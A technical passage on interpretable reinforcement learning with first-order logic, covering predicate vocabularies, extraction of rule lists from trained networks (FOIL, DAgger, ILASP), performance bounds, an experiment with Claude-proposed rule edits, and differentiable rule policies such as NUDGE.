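The small vocabulary for the key-and-door scene had three predicates of arity two (`facing`, `carrying` and `opens`), one of arity one (`locked`) and four objects. That gives 3 × 4² + 4 = 52 possible atoms, of which four were true in the example state. With 100 objects there would be 30,100 possible atoms, and a single predicate of arity three would add a million more. A predicate without arguments adds one atom, regardless of the number of objects.

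Many of the 52 atoms are nonsense, such as `carrying(door, agent)`. If each argument accepts only objects of a suitable type, six remain: three for what the agent can face, and one each for `carrying`, `locked` and `opens`. Since every atom can be true or false, this reduces the number of conceivable descriptions from 2⁵² to 64.

Measurement formats follow the same principle, except that each argument has its own list of values. The slicing agent has nine variables, three indicators in each of three slices. Three directions of change and four quartiles give 12 atoms for each variable, or 108 altogether. Exactly one of each variable's 12 atoms is true at any moment, so there are 12⁹ possible descriptions, about 5.2 billion.

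Adding time multiplies the number of atoms. Saad's lift has 2n + 1 basic facts for n floors, so a ten-floor building has 21. Each fact can appear in `holds` as itself or negated, which gives 42 possibilities. An episode of 20 steps has 21 moments, including the start, so there are 42 × 21 = 882 atoms. With situations, the number of atoms has no limit, because `do` can be applied to its own result forever.

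### 180 nodes against 31,752

The gap between 108 atoms and 5.2 billion descriptions matters when Duttagupta and colleagues compare graph sizes to show how compact their format is. Their tool draws a graph with a node for each symbolic action and an arrow for each change from one action to the next. *EXPLORA* (2023), an earlier tool for the same kind of slicing agent, uses a node for each numerical action. They report that the symbolic format reduces the number of nodes from 31,752 to 180 for the slicing agent (about 99.5%) and from 128 to 75 for the user-scheduling agent (about 40%).

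The larger numbers are counts of joint actions. There are 49 × 48 ÷ 2 = 1,176 ways to divide 50 blocks among three slices if each gets at least one. Each slice also has one of three scheduling methods, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations, so there are 1,176 × 27 = 31,752 joint actions. For the other agent, each of seven users is either served or not, so there are 2⁷ = 128 joint actions.

The smaller numbers instead count nodes that each describe one slice or one user group. For the slicing agent, Duttagupta and colleagues multiply the numbers of slices, change directions, block categories and scheduling methods. A complete action takes three of these nodes. For the user-scheduling agent, they multiply the numbers of groups, quartile labels and percentages (3 × 5 × 5 = 75).

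Counting the numerical actions slice by slice or user by user gives a fairer comparison. Each slice can have 1 to 48 blocks and one of three methods, which makes 144 possibilities per slice and 432 for three slices. Each user has two possibilities, which makes 14 for seven users.

| Agent | Symbolic nodes | Numerical nodes as published | Numerical nodes counted by slice or user |
|---|---|---|---|
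| Slicing | 180 | 31,752 | 432 |
| User scheduling | 75 | 128 | 14 |

On this basis, the symbolic graph is 58% smaller for the slicing agent and more than five times larger for the user-scheduling agent. Counting both sides jointly doesn't support the published figures either. If 180 nodes cover three slices, each slice has 60, and three slices can combine in up to 60³ = 216,000 ways. Many of those combinations can't occur because the blocks have to add up to 50, but the format alone doesn't guarantee a reduction.

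A smaller problem is that the sizes Duttagupta and colleagues list for the slicing agent (three slices, three directions, five categories and three methods) multiply to 135, not 180. Also, 31,752 is an upper limit rather than the size of any actual graph, because *EXPLORA* adds a node only when the agent takes the action.

The symbolic format saves space in one respect, by discarding detail. Suppose the seven users form groups of three, two and two. If only the number served in each group matters, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 joint actions instead of 128.

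Separate nodes also lose the connection between slices. Giving more blocks to broadband leaves fewer for sensors or delay-sensitive traffic, and a joint node records the whole division. In *EXPLORA*, the joint node also stores how every slice's indicators behaved after the action. A graph whose nodes each describe one slice can show that broadband often gets a large share, but not which of the other slices gets fewer blocks as a result.

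### Goals written as atoms

Predicates can describe what an agent should achieve as well as what it does. In a 2025 paper, Ståhlberg and Geffner trained neural networks to solve planning puzzles. An untrained agent almost never solves a large puzzle by chance, so they used hindsight experience replay. After a failed attempt, this method finds a goal that the agent did achieve and stores the attempt as a success at that goal. Ståhlberg and Geffner compared first-order languages for writing these substitute goals.

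Suppose the original goal is a tower with b1 on b2, b2 on b3 and b3 on b4, and an attempt ends with b7 on b9 and every other block on the table. One option is to make the whole final state the goal, including irrelevant facts such as which blocks have nothing on top. Another is to accept only atoms from the original goal, but this attempt achieves none of them. The lifted option accepts `on(X, Y)` with X ≠ Y as a goal, and b7 on b9 satisfies it. The atoms in a lifted goal must also be connected. The program never uses `on(X, Y) ∧ on(Z, W)`, because two separate pairs of blocks aren't part of a tower.

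| Substitute goal | Test puzzles solved, out of 1,500 | Separate maze test |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 765 (51.0%) | Never reached 100% |
| Some of the original ground atoms | 1,236 (82.4%) | Learned nothing |
| Lifted atoms with variables | 1,179 (78.6%) | 100% |

LAMA, an established planning program, solved 80.8% of the same puzzles, and unlike the networks, it could backtrack. The clearest result is that full states make poor goals, because the agent has to reproduce many details that don't matter.

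The maze best shows why variables are useful. Its goal is a single atom, which is true when the agent is at a particular place, so it can't be broken into easier goals. The shortest route in the training mazes took about 65 steps and an attempt lasted at most 100, so random exploration never succeeded in 120 hours of training. With a lifted goal, which has a variable instead of a particular place, any place the agent ends up counts as one it has learned to reach.

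On the main set of puzzles, agents solved 57 more with ground atoms than with the other language, but 44 of those come from a single domain about making sandwiches for children. Ståhlberg and Geffner explain that learning is unreliable there because an agent that runs out of gluten-free ingredients has usually fed some of the children already, so the program stores the dead end as a success. They trained ten networks for each domain and kept the one that did best on a validation set, so a high score can reflect one lucky run. Without this domain, the difference between the two languages is 13 puzzles in 1,400.

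The program uses the variables only while choosing a substitute goal. It then replaces them with actual objects, so the network always receives ground atoms. The comparison is therefore evidence about how to train an agent, but it doesn't show that the trained network represents anything in terms of variables.

### Rules that work on other grid sizes

Garrido-Merchán tested the choice of predicates more directly in his transfer experiment, in which imitators derived on 8×8 key-and-door grids ran unchanged on 6×6 and 16×16 ones. He trained fifteen networks, each from a different random start, and derived five imitators from each: an ordered rule list and four decision trees, two made with each of two standard methods, CART and VIPER. For each method, one tree used the rule list's agent-relative predicates and the other used the absolute coordinates of the agent and the objects.

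The table gives the average return over the middle half of the fifteen results, along with the typical size of each imitator.

| Policy | 6×6 | 8×8 (training size) | 16×16 | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Rule list | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| CART tree, same predicates | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER tree, same predicates | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
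| CART tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

Returns are higher on the largest grid because it allows more steps, so they aren't evidence of better play. Under this environment's reward formula, a return of 0.988 means that the agent used about 1.3% of its allowed steps, and 0.947 means about 5.9%.

The rule list beat the coordinate trees in all fifteen cases at both new sizes. An absolute coordinate picks out a different part of the room once the grid changes size, so the trees' choices no longer fit the situation. Garrido-Merchán writes that the coordinate trees match the others on the training size, 8×8, but his own figures show that they lost more than a third of the network's return there. They therefore did badly at the new sizes partly because they were already imitating the network poorly.

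The rule list from the first of the fifteen networks has eight rules. In the notation used here, `next_step(o, a)` means that action a, a turn or a step forward, is the next move on a shortest path to object o:

```
1   a           ←  next_step(goal, a)
2   pickup      ←  facing_key
3   toggle      ←  facing_door ∧ carrying_key
4   toggle      ←  facing_door
5   a           ←  next_step(key, a)
6   a           ←  next_step(door, a)
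7   turn_right  ←  ¬facing_clear
8   toggle      ←  (no conditions)
```

At the start of an episode the locked door blocks every path to the goal, so rule 1 doesn't apply. The agent isn't next to anything useful either, so it follows rule 5 and goes to the key. When it faces the key, rule 2 applies and it picks the key up. The key is then no longer on the floor, so the search for a path to it fails, and the agent follows rule 6 to the door. It opens the door using rule 3. Now there is a path to the goal, and the agent follows rule 1 for every remaining move.

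Rule 3 could be deleted without changing the agent's behaviour, because whenever its conditions hold, those of rule 4 hold too, and both rules choose `toggle`. However, a reader might take rule 3 as evidence that the program checks for the key before it tries the door.

In the episode just described, only two actions, picking up the key and opening the door, come from rules that don't use `next_step`. The others come from a path search that Garrido-Merchán wrote by hand. The search explores free cells outwards from the agent, treats walls and the locked door as obstacles, and returns the next move. It works on a grid of any size because it is a general pathfinding algorithm. In his program for a similar task, the rules and the code behind their predicates come to about 133 lines, only eight of which are rules.

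The path search may have caused the success, but the rule format didn't, since trees transferred too. Every imitator that worked on the new sizes had access to the path search, and no imitator had the other predicates, such as `facing_key`, without it. No tree used plain relative positions, such as "the key is three columns to the right", which also keep their meaning when the grid grows. The experiment therefore shows that absolute coordinates are a bad vocabulary for this task, but not which part of the better vocabulary was responsible for the transfer.

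The network also transferred, although it received numbers and had no first-order predicates. The rule list therefore preserved an ability the network already had, but it may not have preserved how the network does it. The list's agreement with the network was 91%, well below the 99% of the trees built on the same predicates, yet it transferred just as well. A shortest-path search can get the list to the goal even where the network would have taken another route.

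### Deriving predicates from the reward

Garrido-Merchán notes that his method can combine the predicates in a vocabulary but can't invent one that is missing. Gretton and Thiébaux partly get around this limit with regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true after it.

In the blocks problem, they start from the condition for the reward, that every block is where it should be. Regressing this through the action of moving x onto y gives a new formula, which is true when the move is possible and each required pair of blocks is either the one the move creates or already in place and left there. This formula defines the property "one move away from finished", which nobody had to specify in advance. Regressing it again gives "two moves away", and so on. Their program produced the formulas for 100 steps in under a minute, and a learning program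 then selected the useful ones.

The method needs a logical description of the reward and of everything each action changes. A designer can write one for stacking blocks. No such description exists for a mobile network, because the effect of an action depends on traffic and radio conditions that nobody has fully described. People also still have to choose the predicates.

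## Extracting logical rules from a trained network

Once someone has chosen the predicates, a program can search for rules that reproduce the behaviour of a trained network. The network is called the *teacher* and the rule set the *student*. The student's *fidelity* is the share of states in which it picks the teacher's action, usually with more weight on states that come up often. To make his rule lists, Garrido-Merchán records the teacher's choices, grows an ordered list of rules that fits them, writes the list out as a program, and then edits it.

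### Recording the teacher's choices

His most detailed test uses KeyDoor, a simpler version of the key-and-door scene. A wall with one door separates two rooms four rows high, one three columns wide and the other two. The agent can move in four directions without turning, pick up the key when standing on it, and toggle the door from a neighbouring cell. Every step gives a reward of −0.01, reaching the goal adds 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so an episode of n steps returns 1.99 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. The best possible average return over all starting positions is 0.812, which corresponds to about ten steps.

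The agent can reach only 16,944 states in KeyDoor, so a program can run the network on every one. The network gives each action a probability, and Garrido-Merchán records only the most probable action. The student therefore imitates a *greedy* version of the teacher, which always takes that action, whereas during training the network *samples* its actions according to their probabilities. The two versions can perform very differently. If the most probable action in some state is to walk into a wall, the greedy version stays there until time runs out, while the sampling version eventually takes another action.

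### When nobody can list the states

Copying the teacher's observed actions, the obvious approach when there is no list of states, often fails. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that one wrong action can take the student to a state the teacher never visited. The student has no examples to follow there, so further mistakes become likely.

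Suppose a student errs in 1% of the states on the teacher's usual path, and its first error takes it so far off the path that every later action is wrong too. Over 100 steps, it will make about 37 mistakes on average. If it could return to the path immediately after each error, it would average one. In general, if a student errs in a share ε of the teacher's states and the penalty at each step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. Ross and colleagues point to tasks in which the excess grows with the square of T.

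Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Let the teacher act, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new student on everything, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the student that did best on a validation test. A frozen network is a convenient teacher because the algorithm can query it any number of times, even about states the network would never have entered.

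With DAgger, the excess cost grows in proportion to uTε, plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on the collected data and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small, but if one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. The proof also assumes a learning method whose average error approaches that of the best available student. A greedy search for rules isn't guaranteed to do this, so a rule list trained with DAgger benefits from the extra examples but lacks the guarantee. The benefit can still be large. In a simulated spacecraft landing, Garrido-Merchán's rule lists crashed at every level of detail when trained only on the teacher's own flights, but the finer ones earned positive returns when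 trained with DAgger.

### Growing the rules

The search for rules follows FOIL, a program that learns definitions from lists of facts (Quinlan, 1990, *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*). FOIL has two nested loops. The outer loop finds a rule that accounts for some of the positive examples, removes those examples and repeats the process on the rest. The inner loop builds each rule by starting with no conditions and adding them one at a time until no negative example satisfies the rule.

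Quinlan illustrates this with nine points joined by one-way links. The task is to define `can_reach(x, y)`, given the pairs for which it is true. Of the 81 possible pairs, ten are directly linked, and all ten are positive, so the first rule is finished after one condition:

```
can_reach(x, y) ← linked(x, y)
```

For the second rule, FOIL starts with `linked(x, z)`, which brings in a new variable. That leaves 18 positive and 54 negative combinations of x, y and z. To choose the next condition, it calculates a gain for each candidate:

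gain = p × [ log₂(share positive after) − log₂(share positive before) ]

Here p is the number of positive combinations that satisfy the new condition. The share before is 18 ÷ 72 = ¼. Adding `can_reach(z, y)` keeps ten positive combinations and no negative ones, so its gain is 10 × (0 + 2) = 20. Adding `linked(z, y)` keeps only six, for a gain of 12. FOIL picks the first:

```
can_reach(x, y) ← linked(x, z) ∧ can_reach(z, y)
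```

The two rules together hold for any network of points because the second refers to the relation it defines. The same kind of recursion would define `above` from `on` for columns of any height, which a single first-order formula can't do.

Garrido-Merchán's learner keeps the two loops but puts an action on the left of each rule, allows at most three conditions, and scores each rule by multiplying its coverage by its precision. Precision is the share of states satisfying the conditions where the rule gives the teacher's action. The score makes sense if coverage means the total weight of the states the rule gets right. If coverage meant the weight of all states satisfying the conditions, the product would be the weight of the correct ones, and adding a condition could never raise it.

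The two scores can disagree. Suppose the teacher toggles in 250 of 1,000 equally common states. One candidate rule applies to 60 states and is right in all of them, while another applies to 320 and is right in 140. The broad rule scores slightly higher on coverage times precision, 61.25 to 60, but the narrow rule scores higher on FOIL's gain, 120 to 113. If the broad rule comes first in an ordered list, it gives the wrong action in 180 states, and no later rule can correct it.

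Both methods are greedy, meaning that they add the best condition available at each step without checking whether it leads to the best complete rule. Quinlan warns that a choice that is good locally can be bad overall, so FOIL deletes unnecessary conditions from each finished rule. It can also accept an imperfect rule that is at least 85% accurate when a perfect one would take more information to write down than the examples it explains.

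FOIL's rules contain only the conditions needed to separate the examples. From two arches and two structures that weren't arches, it learned that block A forms an arch with B and C if B is to the left of C, B supports A, and B and C don't touch. It did not require C to support A, because the four examples could be separated without that condition. A rule list extracted from a network has the same weakness. If a rule doesn't mention the door, the network's actions in the recorded states could be explained without it, but the network may still respond to the door.

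When the learner finds no more useful rules for the remaining states, it adds a default rule without conditions, which gives the teacher's most common action in those states. It then writes the list as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each rule ends with an instruction to stop searching, which enforces the list's order. Garrido-Merchán checked that Prolog chose the same action as his reference code in every reachable state of KeyDoor.

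### What a disagreement can cost

A student that chooses a different action from its teacher in 5% of states might lose no reward, or it might never reach the goal. To find out which, Garrido-Merchán uses an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002.

Write V(s) for the return that the student collects on average when it starts in state s. The *advantage* of the teacher's action in s is what the student would gain by taking that action once and then going back to its own rules:

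A(s) = average of [ r + γV(s′) ] − V(s)

where r is the reward for the teacher's action and s′ is the next state. Now let the teacher act for a whole episode, and add up the advantages at every step, discounted by γ for each step of delay. The term γV(s′) from one step cancels the term −V(s) from the next. All that survives is the teacher's total reward minus V at the starting state, which is the difference between the two returns. If J_T and J_S are the average returns of teacher and student, then

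J_T − J_S = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d(s) A(s)

where d(s) is the share of the teacher's time spent in state s, with later visits discounted. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Where the student agrees with the teacher, the advantage is zero, since the student would have taken that action anyway. Only the disagreements count. If no single reward is larger than R_max in size, no return is larger than R_max/(1 − γ), and no advantage can exceed twice that. Let ε be the share of the teacher's time spent in states where the two disagree. Then

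J_T − J_S ≤ 2 R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

For KeyDoor, R_max is 0.99, the reward for a step that reaches the goal. With 5% disagreement the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.05 ÷ 0.01² = 990. This is useless because returns in KeyDoor lie between −1 and 1, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 2. The bound drops below 2 only when the student disagrees in about one state in 10,000 or fewer. The formula has a square for the same reason that Ross and colleagues have a T², which is that a mistake can happen at any of many steps and the worst mistakes spoil all the steps that follow.

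The tighter version, which Garrido-Merchán calls a certificate, replaces the worst possible cost of a disagreement with its actual cost:

|J_T − J_S| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) |A(s)|, over the states where they disagree

For students of fully trained networks, this is 0.073. Each disagreement therefore accounts for an average of 0.073 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or about 0.015, compared with 198 in the first bound.

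The true gap is also 0.073. The certificate is exact when all the advantages have the same sign, because then none of them cancel. In all fifteen cases, the student's action was at least as good as the teacher's in every state where they differed, so the certificate measures how much better the student is. With undertrained networks, some disagreements helped the student and others hurt it, so the certificate was 0.739 although the true gap was 0.366.

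The certificate is limited in practice because it requires a list of all reachable states and the exact effect of every action in each of them. With that information, one can calculate both returns and subtract one from the other to get the exact gap, so no bound is needed. The separate terms of the sum are more useful than the total because they show which disagreements matter and where the rules need work.

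### Editing the list to raise its return

In the last stage, a program tries adding a more specific rule, reordering the rules or deleting one. It keeps a change only if the student's exact return rises by at least a fixed margin. The program can calculate that return without running any episodes by solving a system of 16,944 linear equations, one for each state. Each equation sets the state's value, V(s), equal to the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next state.

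Such a search always ends. If the return starts at 0.603, can't exceed 0.812 and must rise by at least 0.001 with each edit, there can be at most 209 edits. But the search can stop at a list that no single edit improves enough, even though a better list exists.

Garrido-Merchán trained fifteen networks until their greedy versions succeeded at least 95% of the time, and stopped training another fifteen after 299,008 steps, when their greedy versions still performed poorly. The table gives the results for both groups. The networks' returns are approximate because they are calculated from the average differences he reports.

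| | Fully trained | Undertrained |
|---|---|---|
| Network, sampling its actions | about 0.77 | about 0.71 |
| Network, greedy (the version imitated) | about 0.74 | about 0.24 |
| Rule list before editing | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| Rule list after editing | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Disagreement with greedy network before editing | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Disagreement with greedy network after editing | 5.0% | 31.5% |

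The lists from fully trained networks were already optimal, and the search left them unchanged. Editing improved ten of the fifteen lists from undertrained networks, and none needed more than two edits. Fourteen of the fifteen ended up optimal, and the other scored 0.8108. All fifteen did better than the sampling version of their network after editing, whereas ten had done worse before.

One of the edited programs reads as follows, where `direction_to(o, d)` means that d is the first move on a shortest path to object o:

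```
1   move(d)      ←  direction_to(goal, d)
2   pickup       ←  on_key ∧ ¬door_open ∧ ¬same_room_as_goal
3   move(d)      ←  direction_to(key, d)
4   toggle       ←  next_to_door ∧ carrying_key
5   move(d)      ←  direction_to(door, d) ∧ carrying_key
6   pickup       ←  ¬next_to_door
7   move(up)     ←  (no conditions)
8   move(right)  ←  (no conditions)
```

The first five rules are enough to fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal. Rule 8 can never apply, because rule 7 always does. Removing rule 8 wouldn't raise the return, so the search doesn't favor removing it.

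### A better policy and a worse explanation

The rule lists perform better than the greedy networks they imitate, even before any editing. A single rule covers many states, so if the network moves the agent toward the key in most of them, the rule does so in all of them. The hand-written path search also helps, and with it five short rules solve the task perfectly.

Editing then makes the list differ even more from the network. The search checks only the return, so it readily replaces an action that matches the network's with one that earns a higher return. This is why disagreement and return both rise in the undertrained group. Garrido-Merchán describes the result as "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone".

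The edited programs are excellent controllers to run in place of the network, but they are misleading as explanations of it, because an explanation has to include the network's mistakes and this kind of editing removes them. The greedy versions of the undertrained networks fail in about 30% of episodes, while the edited programs never fail. An engineer who read a program to find out when the network gets stuck would conclude that it never does.

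The unedited list is a better candidate for an explanation, but it still disagrees with the undertrained networks in more than a quarter of states, weighted by how often the network visits them. To find a more faithful list, the search would have to accept edits that raise agreement with the network even when they lower the return.

### Edits proposed by a language model

The search tests every edit in the same way, so the edits can come from any source. Garrido-Merchán gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the unedited lists from three of the undertrained networks and asked it to find faults and propose repairs. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key had an extra condition about the door, so an agent next to the door without the key had no rule that sent it to the key and got stuck. For each list, Claude proposed a version of the rule without that condition, and for one list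 it also proposed a rule for picking up the key.

All four edits passed the test. The returns of the three lists rose from 0.498, 0.498 and 0.344 to the optimum of 0.812. The random search had reached the same result after calculating the returns of 65, 98 and 57 candidate lists, while each of Claude's edits needed only one calculation.

The saving matters little in KeyDoor, where the whole random search takes less than a second. It would matter more in a task where each evaluation requires thousands of simulated episodes, but the test would then no longer be exact and could accept a bad edit by luck. Three lists are also a very small sample, and the edits came from an interactive session that nobody can repeat exactly, though anyone can rerun the test on the saved edits. Still, the experiment shows one advantage of rules over weights, because a reader could find the fault in the program's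 text and fix it by deleting a condition.

### Learning answer set rules from recorded behaviour

FOIL is an inductive logic programming system. Veronese and colleagues explain agents with a more recent one, ILASP, which learns answer set programs. Such a program describes what a solution must look like, and a solver finds the sets of atoms that qualify, called *answer sets*. A program can have several answer sets or none. Conditions may include `not` before an atom, which means that the program gives no way to derive that atom.

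Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, explain the system with three coins. ILASP takes three inputs: background knowledge (`c1`, `c2` and `c3` are coins), a description of the rules it may use, and examples. Each example lists atoms that some answer set must contain and atoms that the same answer set must not contain. ILASP returns the shortest program that satisfies all the examples. If the only example is a throw of heads, tails, heads, the shortest program just states those three facts. After a second throw of heads, heads, tails, no list of facts fits both, and ILASP finds a general program:

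```
heads(x) ← coin(x) ∧ not tails(x)
tails(x) ← coin(x) ∧ not heads(x)
```

This allows every combination, including tails for the first coin, which had come up heads both times.

To apply ILASP to an agent, Veronese and colleagues turn every recorded step into an example. One of their tasks is a simulated warehouse in which two agents fetch shelves that are due for delivery. Suppose an agent is carrying nothing, a shelf it should fetch is one cell to the north, and it moves forward. The example is then:

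```
context:        ego(n), good_shelf(north, 1)
must include:   forward
must exclude:   left, right, load
```

The context holds for this example alone, so thousands of different situations can share one learning task. For the warehouse, ILASP learned this rule among others:

```
forward ← ego(n) ∧ good_shelf(north, v) ∧ v ≤ 1
```

The rules have no order, so if the rules for `forward` and `left` both apply in a recorded state, the program derives both actions and fails the example. In an ordered list, the earlier rule would take precedence and could hide a fault in the later one. If an agent took different actions in two states with the same atoms, no program without choices can satisfy both examples. For such cases, ILASP lets the user put a penalty on each example. It then minimises the length of the program plus the penalties for the examples the program fails. With a penalty of 1 per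 example, a four-atom rule is worth adding only if the program then satisfies more than four further examples.

Law and colleagues explain why ILASP can't build a program rule by rule as FOIL does. Suppose a learner has found `forward ← not blocked`, which accounts for many examples, and later adds a rule that makes `blocked` true when a shelf is ahead. The new rule cancels `forward` in states that the first rule had covered. ILASP therefore learns whole programs. Some versions find the shortest program that fits a few examples, look for a recorded example it fails, add that example to the set and search again for a completely new program. Veronese and colleagues make little use of ILASP's ability to learn whole programs, because their conditions contain plain atoms and numerical comparisons, without `not`.

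Guaranteeing a shortest program takes a lot of computation, because every version of ILASP that Law and colleagues describe begins by listing all the rules it might use. In the warehouse, there are 96 conditions that combine one of three kinds of object, one of four directions and one of eight distance limits, plus three for what the agent is carrying. Choosing up to three of these 99 conditions gives about 162,000 combinations, or 647,000 rules for four actions. A newer system, FastLAS, generates a much smaller set of rules that is certain to contain a best solution. It can't learn recursive rules or invent predicates, but rules that map a state directly to an action don't require either.

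The warehouse rules are readable, but they are easy to misinterpret. Under one rule, the agent loads when it is carrying nothing and a shelf for delivery is at distance zero to both the east and the south. Veronese and colleagues explain it as a rule for an agent one cell below the shelf, but two distances of zero mean the shelf is in the agent's own cell. Their rules for `forward` also use predicates that give the compass direction of each object but not which way the agent is facing. Unless those directions are relative to the agent, the rules don't determine whether a step forward leads toward the shelf or away from it.

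The rules also reproduce only a small part of the agents' behaviour. Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules yield the agent's actual action, and the share peaked at almost 30% of steps. Always naming the most common of the four actions would be right at least 25% of the time. Rules for loading matched the agents' behaviour much better than rules for moving. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to the many interchangeable ways of getting around. For example, three left turns have the same effect as one right turn.

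All of these examples come from states that the trained agents entered. ILASP's search for examples that a program fails is a little like DAgger, but it searches only the existing recordings. Nobody runs the rules in the warehouse and records which actions the network would choose in the states they lead to.

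## Agents that decide by first-order rules

A rule list extracted from a network can produce different decisions from the network. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the rules directly on reward, so that the rules are the policy. Such a policy may still be harder to understand than it looks.

*Relational reinforcement learning* (2001) presented an early agent of this kind. The agent learns the value of each action, meaning the return it can expect after taking that action, and stores these values in a tree that branches on first-order conditions. Suppose the task is to put block `a` on block `b`, with a reward of 1 for finishing and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The tree could give a value of 1 to moving `a` onto `b`, and 0.9 to removing the only block in the way, whichever block that is. The agent picks the action with the highest value.

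Jiang and Luo point out that these early methods worked poorly on larger tasks and people usually had to supply extra predicates, such as one that counts blocks. The methods also relied on all-or-nothing choices, such as which condition a branch should test. Gradient methods, which train neural networks through many small adjustments, can't adjust such choices.

### Rules with adjustable weights

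In differentiable rule learning, a program gives a weight to each rule in a list of candidates. Atoms get truth values between 0 and 1, and smooth arithmetic replaces "and" and "or". The program can then calculate how a small change in any weight would change the agent's behaviour.

Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, describe a system of this kind called NUDGE. In one of their games, GetOut, the agent must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding an enemy. It can go left, go right, jump or stay idle. Two of the rules it learned, in the notation used here, are:

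```
0.57   jump   ←  enemy(x) ∧ closeby(agent, x)
0.29   right  ←  key(y) ∧ right_of(y, agent) ∧ ¬has_key(agent)
```

Suppose the agent has no key, `closeby` has a truth value of 0.8 for the enemy, and `right_of` has a truth value of 0.9 for the key. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply the truth values of each rule's conditions. This gives 0.8 for the first rule and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the second.
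2. Repeat this for every choice of objects and combine the results with a smooth "or", τ log(e^(x₁/τ) + e^(x₂/τ) + …), which is close to the largest of them when τ is small. If a second enemy scored 0.3 and τ were 0.1, the result for `jump` would be 0.801 instead of 0.8.
3. Multiply by the weights. `jump` gets 0.57 × 0.8 = 0.456 and `right` gets 0.29 × 0.9 = 0.261.
4. If some rules have conditions that other rules conclude, apply all the rules again to the updated truth values. Here one round is enough.
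5. Turn the values into probabilities. NUDGE uses the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its value.

The last step matters, so the table compares NUDGE's formula for it with Jiang and Luo's decoder, which uses the values directly and shares any remainder equally.

| Action | Value | Probability with softmax | Probability with Jiang and Luo's decoder |
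|---|---|---|---|
| `jump` | 0.456 | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| `right` | 0.261 | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| `left` | 0 | 20.5% | 7.1% |
| `idle` | 0 | 20.5% | 7.1% |

Softmax can make an action with value 1 only about 2.7 times as likely as one with value 0, unless a program rescales the values first. Without rescaling, even a rule with full weight and perfectly true conditions would lead to its action just 48% of the time. Jiang and Luo designed their decoder so that the agent must push its weights towards 1 to act decisively. They found that training produced convoluted policies when only the relative sizes of the values mattered.

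To learn, the agent compares what happened with what it expected. A second network, the critic, estimates the return V(s) from each state. If the agent jumps, the surprise is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

With a reward of −0.1, a discount factor of 0.99, and estimates of 2 before the jump and 3 after it, δ is −0.1 + 2.97 − 2 = 0.87. The jump went better than expected, so the program changes the weights to make it more likely. Each weight moves by the step size times δ times the derivative of the logarithm of the jump's probability. That derivative is (1 − 0.324) × 0.8 = 0.541 for the first rule's weight and −0.266 × 0.9 = −0.240 for the second's. If the step size is 0.1, the weights become 0.617 and 0.269. (NUDGE's weights are themselves the output of a softmax over the candidates, so it adjusts the numbers behind them.)

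### More than one rule behind an action

Several rules usually decide each action in a weighted program, whereas only one does in an ordered rule list. Jiang and Luo trained an agent to walk from the lower left corner of a 5×5 grid to a goal in the lower right, going around a cliff along the bottom. Their program includes one rule for going right anywhere above the bottom row, with weight 0.990, and two for going down in the last column, with weights 0.561 and 0.411. The two downward rules have the same meaning, but one uses an extra predicate with weight 0.988.

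All three rules apply when the agent reaches the last column. The downward rules together give 0.561 × 0.988 + 0.411 = 0.965, while going right gets 0.990, so the agent goes down 49% of the time and right into the wall 51% of the time. On average it wastes about one step there, which lowers its return by 0.02. This roughly accounts for the gap between its return of 0.862 and the best possible 0.880.

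The explanation "It went down because it was in the last column" is correct, but it omits that the agent was slightly more likely to hit the wall, and it doesn't correspond to any single rule. Deleting the lighter of the two downward rules, which looks redundant, would lower the probability of a downward move to 36%.

Published programs can also omit rules that still carry weight. In GetOut, NUDGE uses five sets of weights, each dividing a total of 1 among ten candidate rules. The printed program shows only the heaviest rule from each set. The rule for fetching the key has a weight of 0.291, so the other nine candidates in its set share the remaining 0.709. In three of the five sets, the heaviest rule is the same one for going to the door. Delfosse and colleagues suggest pruning rules with low weights after training, which makes the program easier to read but can change the probabilities.

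Rules trained in this way can still generalise well. In Jiang and Luo's stacking task, a network earned 0.940 with the four blocks used for training and −0.980 with seven, while the rules earned 0.910 and 0.828. The rules used the predicates `on` and `top`, whereas the network received a grid of labelled block positions, so part of the rules' advantage may come from their vocabulary. The network did better in some tests, beating the rules from all three new starting positions when a random wind sometimes pushed the agent towards the cliff, but it failed on larger grids.

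### Searching for rules with a trained network

A program can only give weight to rules on its list of candidates. Jiang and Luo generate the list from templates that specify details such as how many variables a rule may have. Delfosse and colleagues object that the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. NUDGE uses a trained network to keep the list short.

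Like FOIL, the search starts with a very simple rule for each action and adds one condition at a time. To score a new rule, the program builds a policy from that rule alone and compares its action probabilities with the network's in a sample of states. It corrects the score for how often the rule's conditions hold, since a very general rule would otherwise have an advantage. The best few rules go on to the next round. Finally, the program assigns random weights to all the rules it has kept and trains them on reward, with the help of the network's critic.

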